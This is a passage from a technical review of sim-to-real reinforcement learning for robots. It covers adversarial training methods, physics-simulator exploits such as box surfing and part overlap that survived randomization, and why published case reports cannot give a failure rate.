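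### Adversaries that learn too fast

In a zero-sum game, the adversary is not penalized for pushing harder. According to *Taming the Adversary*, it can also learn faster than the protagonist, so the protagonist faces strong pushes before it can do the task. Almost every action then leads to failure, and the returns contain little information about how to improve.

The paper's remedy, called cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), borrows its form from H-infinity control. It divides the total cost C, which is high when the controller does badly, by the total squared force W. For numerical stability, the program works with the logarithm,

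$$L = \ln C - \ln W.$$

The controller is trained to lower L and the adversary to raise it. Doubling every push quadruples W, so it raises L only if the cost more than quadruples. The controller's updates differ from those in the ordinary game only in size, not direction, so the method works by restraining the adversary.

On the two-link pendulum, CoDRA clearly helped. Without disturbance its average cost was 0.08, compared with 0.91 for the next best method, which used untrained random pushes. Under a constant force of 4, CoDRA's cost was 2.63 and the poles fell in 8% of episodes. RARL was second at 5.13, and the poles fell in at least 54% of episodes with every method in the main comparison except CoDRA. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, the poles fell in 78% of episodes with CoDRA, and it was only marginally better than RARL.

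The results for changed masses were less convincing. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations, but its average over all nine did not differ significantly from that of random pushes. When the upper link was twice as heavy as normal and the lower one half as heavy, CoDRA did much worse than a method that disturbs the controller's actions (6.17 against 1.65). On the single pendulum in normal conditions, its cost was higher than that of ordinary training (1.91 against 0.61). The paper suggests that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one would cause falls that the controller cannot recover from.

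Neither task involves a foot striking the floor, so the experiments could not show how the ratio affects contact exploits. The ratio should favor a push that spoils a precisely timed stamp, since a small force at the right moment causes a large loss. A push that opposes a strong throw for a whole stride would score badly, because it uses a lot of force for a modest effect.

### Over-cautious policies and predictable pushes

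Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to keep or change lanes in a simulated car. The adversary altered the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. The researchers observed three kinds of failure in the zero-sum game:

- The protagonist became too cautious and drove inefficiently.
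- It failed early in training and never recovered.
- The adversary always applied the largest disturbance, and the protagonist learned to expect exactly that.

If the adversary is predictable, a policy can also learn to keep exploiting a simulator artifact. For example, a stamping walker whose foot always receives the same downward push can learn to start each stamp a little higher. The push then no longer spoils the timing, and the walker can exploit the artifact again.

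Ma and colleagues gave the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbance below the maximum. While the protagonist is weak, a small disturbance does about as much damage as a large one, so the adversary gets more reward by taking the bonus. As the protagonist improves, larger disturbances become worthwhile. The researchers also tried neural fictitious self-play, in which each learner trains against an average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of its latest version, so a trick that works only against the current adversary gets less reward.

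Combining both changes worked best. The resulting policy had no collisions under random disturbances with occasional extreme values, or against an adversary trained to defeat it. When the vehicle dynamics were changed, it was safer than the ordinarily trained policy but slightly less efficient. Most of the other policies trained against an adversary were both less safe and less efficient than the ordinarily trained one. The researchers attribute this to the game between policy and adversary settling on poor solutions.

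One of the changes they tested was a limit on steering speed, which the training simulator lacked. In training, the wheels turned to the commanded angle at once. In the test simulator, which was meant to resemble a real test vehicle, the steering angle could change by at most 4.5 degrees in each 0.05-second step. The adversary could alter the steering by up to 4 degrees, which is enough to imitate this delay only when the policy changes its command by 8.5 degrees or less. If a policy swung the wheels from full left to full right, a change of 40 degrees, they would be 35.5 degrees short of the commanded angle after the first step, far more than the adversary could produce. The study does not report how often its policies steered so abruptly.

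Simulator errors can also make the protagonist over-cautious. The adversary learns in the same faulty simulator and is rewarded for anything that makes the protagonist fail. For example, it might learn to press the walker's foot into the floor so that the contact solver throws the whole body over. The protagonist would then learn to guard against an event that cannot happen on a real robot. Adversarial training could therefore replace one dependence on the contact solver with another.

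### Herds of adversaries

An adversary trained by small improvements may settle on a push that is damaging but far from the worst possible, which leaves the protagonist weak against all other pushes. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) replaced the single adversary with ten. In each round, the program runs the protagonist against all ten and trains only the three that damage it most. It then ranks all ten again and trains the protagonist against the three most damaging.

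Averaging over three opponents is also meant to make the policy less cautious. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can set physical parameters to impossible values. The controller then performs worse in real conditions because it was trained to handle ones that never occur. With three opponents, an unrealistic attack by one of them makes up only part of the training.

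The theory behind the herd does not show that ten adversaries are enough. The paper argues that a modest number of sufficiently different adversaries can stand in for all possible ones, but its theorem gives only a minimum size of r/ε for such a set, where r is the largest difference that the choice of adversary can make to the return and ε is the accuracy wanted. Averaging over the three worst adversaries makes the objective less pessimistic only while they differ from one another. If all three learned the same strongest attack, their average would equal the single worst case.

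The researchers compared the herd with ordinary training, RARL, and an earlier method that draws one adversary at random from a population. They used ten random seeds and tested the policies without disturbances and against new adversaries trained to defeat them. The table shows normalized returns.

| Training | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, worst adversary | HalfCheetah, undisturbed | HalfCheetah, worst adversary | Walker2d, undisturbed | Walker2d, worst adversary |
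|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| RARL | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Random member of a population | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Herd | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The herd did best against the worst adversary on every task. Training all ten adversaries in each round instead of the worst three lowered the result on Hopper from 0.84 to 0.63, so concentrating on the worst ones seems to matter. But the herd's advantage depends partly on the learning algorithm. When Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, RARL matched the herd on Hopper against the worst adversary (0.88 versus 0.87) and beat it under random action noise (0.94 versus 0.88).

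RARL does noticeably worse here than in its original paper. On HalfCheetah without disturbances, it earns a lower return than ordinary training, and on Walker2d it doesn't protect against the worst adversary. The returns vary widely, especially on Walker2d, so these results don't clearly contradict the original paper, but they suggest that RARL's gains depend on the details of training.

The herd's adversaries push the same body parts as RARL's adversary. Having ten of them makes it more likely that one will find a push that breaks a fragile exploit, but it would not help against an artifact that the policy can still exploit under every push the engineer allows.

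### A learned adversary on a real robot

An adversary that is too strong wastes training time in a simulator, but on hardware it can break the robot. In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) trained a four-legged robot against a learned adversary without a simulator. A network trained on the robot's recorded movements predicted what would happen next, and the robot used those predictions to choose its stride and stiffness. The adversary added imaginary horizontal forces to the calculation that determines how the robot yields to a push, rather than physically pushing the robot.

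To limit the adversary, the program trains one predictor that receives the disturbance as input and another that does not. If the predictor without this input does much worse, the disturbances are too hard to cope with, and the program weakens the adversary. The forces stayed close to their ordinary level of about 30 newtons in the first half of training and then grew.

Kobayashi tested the robot with a repeating imaginary force of about 150 newtons, roughly the robot's weight. After 40 minutes of training, the robot tried to stand in place and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, it walked in the direction of the force, and its return rose from 682 to 703. It also kept its balance when a person pulled it in four directions.

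This experiment shows that adversarial training can work on hardware, but it doesn't show whether such training prevents exploits of a physics engine, because the robot never trained in one. An automatic limit on the forces can also fail. When Kobayashi extended the training to 120 minutes, the forces became more aggressive and the robot lost its balance more often, because the program was too slow to weaken them again.

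## Exploits that survived randomized training

A learned opponent can also find exploits. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. One to three seekers tried to keep one to three hiders in sight. The players were simulated spheres that could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

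### Surfing on boxes

The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort.

Seekers could surf on boxes because players could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker holding the box beneath it moved the box too. A real rider can push only against the box, which pushes back equally hard, so neither goes anywhere. Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, while the original paper attributes it to the movement action the researchers gave the players. Either way, it is a simulator artifact, because no real player could move like that.

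According to the paper's appendix, games varied in team size, the number and shape of the boxes, starting positions and walls. The appendix lists no variation in friction, mass or any other physical parameter. Surfing therefore survived randomized layouts, but the experiment does not test whether it would have survived randomized dynamics.

Varied layouts may even have helped the seekers discover surfing. When Baker and colleagues reduced the variety step by step, the three settings with random walls produced all six stages of strategy, including surfing, the fifth. The four settings without walls produced at most four stages, so surfing never appeared. But removing the walls also changes the game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

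Randomizing friction would probably not have stopped the surfing. In a simple model where the player and the box slide with the same friction coefficient μ, a player of mass m that drags a box of mass M across the floor needs a force of at least

$$F = \mu\,(m + M)\,g.$$

A player needs exactly the same force to move a box while riding it as while dragging it, because a ridden box presses on the floor with the player's weight as well as its own. Friction high enough to prevent riding would therefore also prevent dragging, which the hiders need to do to build forts. Switching off the force whenever a player leaves the ground would fix the problem directly.

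The researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that surfing surprised them. They logged how far the boxes moved in each game, but surfing raised that figure only slightly, so someone who looked only at the logs might have missed it.

The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort. This works like the adversary in RARL, except that the opponent takes away equipment instead of pushing. The defence was only partial. It left the artifact in the game, and the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered it. Baker and colleagues say this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

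Dharna and colleagues describe two more tricks. In an early version of the game, the playing field had no edge, and the hiders picked up an object as a shield and ran away backwards forever. The researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the area. This trick exploits the rules rather than the physics, since it would also work in a real open field. In the second trick, which does exploit the physics, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Because the angle had to be right, small random forces might have spoiled this trick more easily than the surfing, but the researchers do not report trying them.

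### Parts that overlap during assembly

*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a Franka robot arm in simulation to put pegs into holes and gears onto shafts. The real parts had clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. A peg 0.5 mm narrower than its hole can be at most 0.25 mm off centre before it touches the rim. In a simulator that lets the parts overlap by 1 mm, the peg could go in while 1.25 mm off centre, five times the real margin. A policy could then earn the reward for insertion without learning to align the parts.

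IndustReal randomized the positions and orientations of the arm and the parts at the start of each episode, and added noise to the insertion policies' observations. It did not randomize the dynamics, because the researchers already knew their system's dynamics well. The paper is often relevant to discussions of exploits, but it is therefore not an example of one that survived dynamics randomization.

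They dealt with overlap by measuring it:

1. The program picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg and calculates how deep the deepest of them lies inside the walls of the hole.
2. If the greatest depth in an episode exceeds 1 mm, the program leaves that episode's return out of the policy update.
3. Otherwise it multiplies the return by a weight that shrinks as the overlap grows.

With d for the greatest depth and ε for a constant that sets the scale, the weight is

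$$w = 1 - \tanh\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

An episode without overlap keeps its full return, and one with d equal to ε keeps about 24% of it. (This discourages overlap only if returns are positive. Multiplying a negative return by a small weight would make overlap more attractive.)

Tang and colleagues compared four versions of training on the peg task, with 5,000 simulated trials for each. They counted successes under several limits on overlap, ranging from less than 0.5 mm to no limit. The policy trained with both the cut-off and the weight succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6% of trials, depending on the limit. Policies trained with only one of the two, or neither, succeeded in less than 40% of trials under both the strictest and the most lenient limits.

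The lenient count is the more informative one because a policy that had mastered an overlap exploit should do very well when any overlap is allowed and badly when it is not. The policy trained without overlap checks did badly either way. Overlap seems to have hindered learning more than it rewarded a working exploit, perhaps because returns from faulty episodes pushed the policy in inconsistent directions. The experiment is strong evidence that discounting overlap helps a policy learn to insert pegs, but weak evidence that the policy trained without checks had learned to exploit overlap successfully.

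The method has an advantage over randomization because the engineer needs to know only the symptom, not which solver setting causes it. But the symptom has to be visible. In the PhysX bug that threw cans out of baskets, the engine calculated an overlap between bodies that were not touching. A separate check of the actual shapes, like the one in IndustReal, would probably have found no overlap.

### Joint friction that no draw contained

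In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy for Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot made by Lenovo. During training they varied the inertia and damping of its joints, the strength of its motors, its load, its centre of mass and the friction of the ground (from 0.2 to 2.0), and they gave it random pushes. Despite this randomization, the real robot fell when it walked forwards, though it could walk backwards.

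The simulator had left out static friction in the joints, the resistance a motor must overcome before a joint starts to move. Hu and colleagues model it as a torque that opposes the motion and is the same size at every speed. They measured about 0.44 newton-metres for the robot's lower leg joint, nine times the value for the Unitree Go1, a common four-legged robot. The friction came largely from waterproofing. Removing the sealing rings from a motor reduced its static friction by 70%.

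Randomizing the damping could not make up for the missing joint friction, because damping grows with speed and almost vanishes in a slow joint. The measured damping coefficient was 0.07 newton-metres per radian per second, and training varied it by 20% either way. At one radian per second, that changes a joint's resistance by about 0.014 newton-metres, roughly a thirtieth of the missing friction. Ground friction could not make up for it either, since it acts on the feet. Every draw of the randomized parameters therefore had joints that started moving too easily.

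When Hu and colleagues added the missing friction to the simulator at its full measured value, the simulated robot stood still throughout training. They suggest that the friction filtered out the small, erratic movements from which an untrained policy learns. When they instead introduced the friction gradually to a policy that could already walk, the real robot jittered so badly that it could hardly stand. In the end, they multiplied the measured friction by a random factor between 0 and 1.2. Walking was easier to learn when the factor was near 0, while values close to the measured friction prepared the policy for the real robot.

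They compared this policy with two others, on the robot and in a second simulator, Webots. One of the others was trained using a network that they had fitted to recordings of the robot walking backwards to predict motor torque.

| Training | In Webots | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Usual randomization | Best of the three | Walked backwards, fell forwards |
| Learned motor model | Failed | Walked forwards unsteadily, could not climb stairs |
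| Usual randomization and static friction | Jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | Walked steadily and climbed stairs |

Only the policy that did best in Webots fell when run on the robot. Researchers often test a policy in a second simulator before running it on hardware. This can reveal that the policy relies on one engine's contact solver, but not that it relies on an effect being missing from both simulators, as was presumably the case here.

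Hu and colleagues do not describe the first policy as an exploit, and its commands may just have been too weak. They also give no trial counts. If static friction from the sealing rings caused the falls, the first policy should walk better on a robot without them. Removing the rings would have tested this directly, but the team kept them in the assembled robot to preserve its waterproofing.

### Landings that trip the power protection

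A clearer case comes from acrobatics. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy flips, breakdancing and other fast movements. A first policy learned the movements in a simulator with moderate randomization, including friction coefficients from 0.3 up to 1.6, delays up to 15 ms and random pushes. The researchers then trained a second, smaller network to correct its actions, and added three things to that training one after another:

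- **Motor limits.** A real motor can deliver less torque the faster it turns, and none above a certain speed. Simulators often apply one fixed limit instead.
- **Wider randomization.** Starting positions and speeds varied up to 50% more, the ground got steps of up to 1 cm, and the bounciness of contacts varied from 0 to 0.5.
- **A braking penalty.** The policy lost reward when a joint absorbed too much power.

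On the robot, the results were as follows.

| Training of the correcting network | Flips | Breakdancing | Acrobatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unstable | Unstable | Failed |
| Motor limits | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Motor limits and wider randomization | Stable | Stable | Tripped the power protection |
| All three | Stable | Stable | Stable |

Wider randomization clearly helped with breakdancing, where the timing of contacts matters. It did not solve the problem with acrobatic landings. When the robot lands, its knees bend while the motors resist, so the motors absorb energy like the brakes of an electric car. The power at a joint is its torque times its speed,

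$$P = \tau\,\omega,$$

which is negative during braking. A knee that bends at 10 radians per second against a torque of 60 newton-metres absorbs 600 watts. On the real robot, a surge of this kind can trigger a protective circuit that cuts the power. The simulated motors could absorb any amount without consequences, and no value of friction, bounciness or delay would have changed that.

The penalty that Wang and colleagues added is

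$$\sum_j \left(\frac{\max(-P_j - P_0,\, 0)}{K}\right)^2,$$

where P₀ is the braking power that each joint may absorb for free and K is a scaling constant. Because of the square, a joint that exceeds the allowance by twice as much pays four times the penalty. In practice they applied it to the knees, which take most of the load in movements such as backflips.

Hard braking depends on an effect missing from the simulator, but it may have gained the policy very little. On the most difficult movements, the first policy succeeded in 95.2% of simulated attempts, and the corrected policy, with all three additions, in 95.6%. The robot could evidently make these movements in simulation without braking so hard, although the other two additions may have made up for some loss. If hard braking did gain the policy little, it survived because it did no harm in any draw, and without losses even a tiny gain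 meets the break-even condition.

The ablation rates each group of movements only as stable, unstable or failed, without trial counts. Each row also adds to the one before, so the ablation does not show what the braking penalty would do without the wider randomization. The paper does give counts for the finished policy, which succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts on the robot, including 12 of 15 at acrobatics.

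*OmniXtreme* presents the penalty as protection for the motors. A later project, *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), penalizes braking power above 150 watts to stop policies from exploiting the way the simulator cuts off excessive torque. It also randomizes the stiffness and damping of the simulated ground contact, which few others do, so that the robot can walk on both hard floors and carpet. This randomization might well disrupt a stamping gait, because a softer floor returns the foot's energy differently. But it doesn't change how much braking power a motor can absorb, so the penalty was still necessary.

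### Repairs in other recent projects

Once engineers recognize a missing effect, they can sometimes add it to the randomization. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 moved its ankles too stiffly in the first hardware trials. Stiff ankles cause no problems on a perfectly flat simulated floor, because the foot always lands flat. The researchers added random roughness to the ground so that stiff ankles could cause problems in at least some draws. They introduced it only after the midpoint of the first stage of training, so that the policy could first learn the style of the movements without interference. This order has the same drawback as in EPOpt, since the policy may already have learned to keep its ankles stiff.

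Heat is harder to imitate by varying existing parameters. A humanoid that swings from bar to bar holds its shoulders and elbows near their torque limit for several swings, and the motors warm up. A simulated motor without a temperature can hang on indefinitely in every draw. For *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), the researchers gave each of these joints a heat level I between 0 and 1, which changes at each time step by

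$$\Delta I = \Delta t \left(\frac{\rho}{T_{\text{ch}}} - \frac{I}{T_{\text{leak}}}\right).$$

Here ρ is the torque as a share of the motor's maximum, and the two constants set how fast heat builds up and dissipates. With the researchers' values, any constant torque above a fifth of the maximum eventually raises the heat level to 1. The policy loses reward as the level rises. The researchers estimated the constants from failures on the real robot, so they could model overheating in the simulator only after the real robot had overheated.

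Success in simulation may not reveal such problems. *SwingBot* (2026), another study of swinging humanoids, compared policies with and without a limit that kept their commands within the joints' measured range. Both could complete the task in simulation. But in the torque logs from runs without the limit, the simulator could produce quite different torques for nearly the same joint positions. The real controller did not behave this way, and the limit was necessary for transfer.

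Two other projects took measures against unrealistic contacts but did not report an exploit. *Dex-X* (2026) trained a robot hand with randomized object physics, motor gains and delays, and also averaged each fingertip's force reading over two samples to suppress brief spikes. This halves a one-sample spike in the policy's input but does not change the force on the simulated object. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) varied mass and friction for a walking humanoid and also subtracted reward when points on the robot sank below the terrain. A point 5 cm too deep reduces the reward by 0.25, while walking at exactly the right speed adds 2. The penalty may guard against a contact exploit, but it could equally be meant to keep the feet away from the edges of steps.

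### Why these behaviours survived

An exploit can survive randomization if it raises reward in every draw, if it raises reward on average, or if the policy can tell which draws it works in. The documented cases with randomized dynamics are all of the first kind. No draw in the acrobatics training included a protective circuit, and none in the first hexapod training included static friction in the joints. The hexapod policy may not have gained anything from the omission, so hard braking in the acrobatics training is the better example of an exploit, though the gain from it may have been tiny.

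Engineers can respond to a shared artifact by training in several physics engines. Lei and colleagues trained a humanoid in three simulators at once, IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, and tested it in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. The success rate was 52.8% higher than after training in IsaacSim alone. They did not apply parameter randomization in that test, so it does not show how much training in several engines adds to ordinary randomization.

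The three simulators are also less varied than they seem, because two of them, IsaacGym and IsaacSim, use PhysX. If each simulator runs a third of the episodes, an artifact common to both versions of PhysX appears in two thirds of them. The stamping gait in the earlier example earns a higher return than normal walking once the artifact appears in more than 62% of episodes, so it would still win, with an average return of about 107 against 100. Each episode also runs entirely in one engine, which would give a policy with memory time to identify the engine.

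Lei and colleagues offer a proof that a mixture of simulators comes at least as close to reality as the best single simulator. They assume that some mixture is closer to reality than any of the simulators and then choose the best mixture, so the result isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary one. For example, if one simulator were perfect, adding a bad one would move the mixture further from reality.

None of these reports provides a case with randomized dynamics for the second reason, that an exploit fails in some draws but raises reward on average. The closest case is box surfing, which seekers learned under randomized layouts. Three hiders with three boxes to lock had a much better chance of stopping it than a single hider with nine, who rarely could. The randomly drawn team sizes and numbers of boxes therefore affected whether surfing was possible, and the seekers learned it across the whole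 mixture.

The third reason also lacks a documented case. The seekers had memory and could see the boxes, so they may have surfed only when they found one unlocked. But Baker and colleagues report averages over many games, so we can't tell whether a seeker tried every time or checked first. The controller that made fireballs vanish in the learned Doom game is not a documented case either, because nobody counted how often it did so as the randomness increased.

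These two groups may be empty because such exploits are rare, or because they are hard to see. Nobody has a reason to look for an exploit that the policy stops using on the robot. In contrast, effects missing from the simulator, such as heat and braking power, cause visible failures on hardware.

### Why counting cases does not give a failure rate

When randomization removes an exploit early in training, the policy never displays it, and researchers have nothing to report. Case reports therefore cannot show how often randomization works. Suppose a hundred projects would each have produced an exploit without randomization. Five reports would appear if randomization removed 90 of these exploits and researchers noticed and published half of the rest, but also if it removed none and researchers noticed and published one in twenty.

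Robotics papers usually present a system that works and mention a failure when the researchers have a remedy for it, so unsolved exploits and projects abandoned because of them are less likely to be published. Other papers describe transfer problems only in general terms. *ReDex* (2026), for example, notes that contact mechanics still hinder the transfer of robot-hand policies despite randomization, but this could refer to exploits, wrong parameter values or both.

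A stated purpose is also weaker evidence than an observed behaviour. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* says that a penalty prevents exploits, but this is the reason for a design choice adopted from *OmniXtreme*, so the two papers should not be counted as independent observations. Of the cases here, the acrobatic landings come closest to a rerun with only the artifact removed, but the braking penalty changed the reward and left the faulty simulated motor unchanged.
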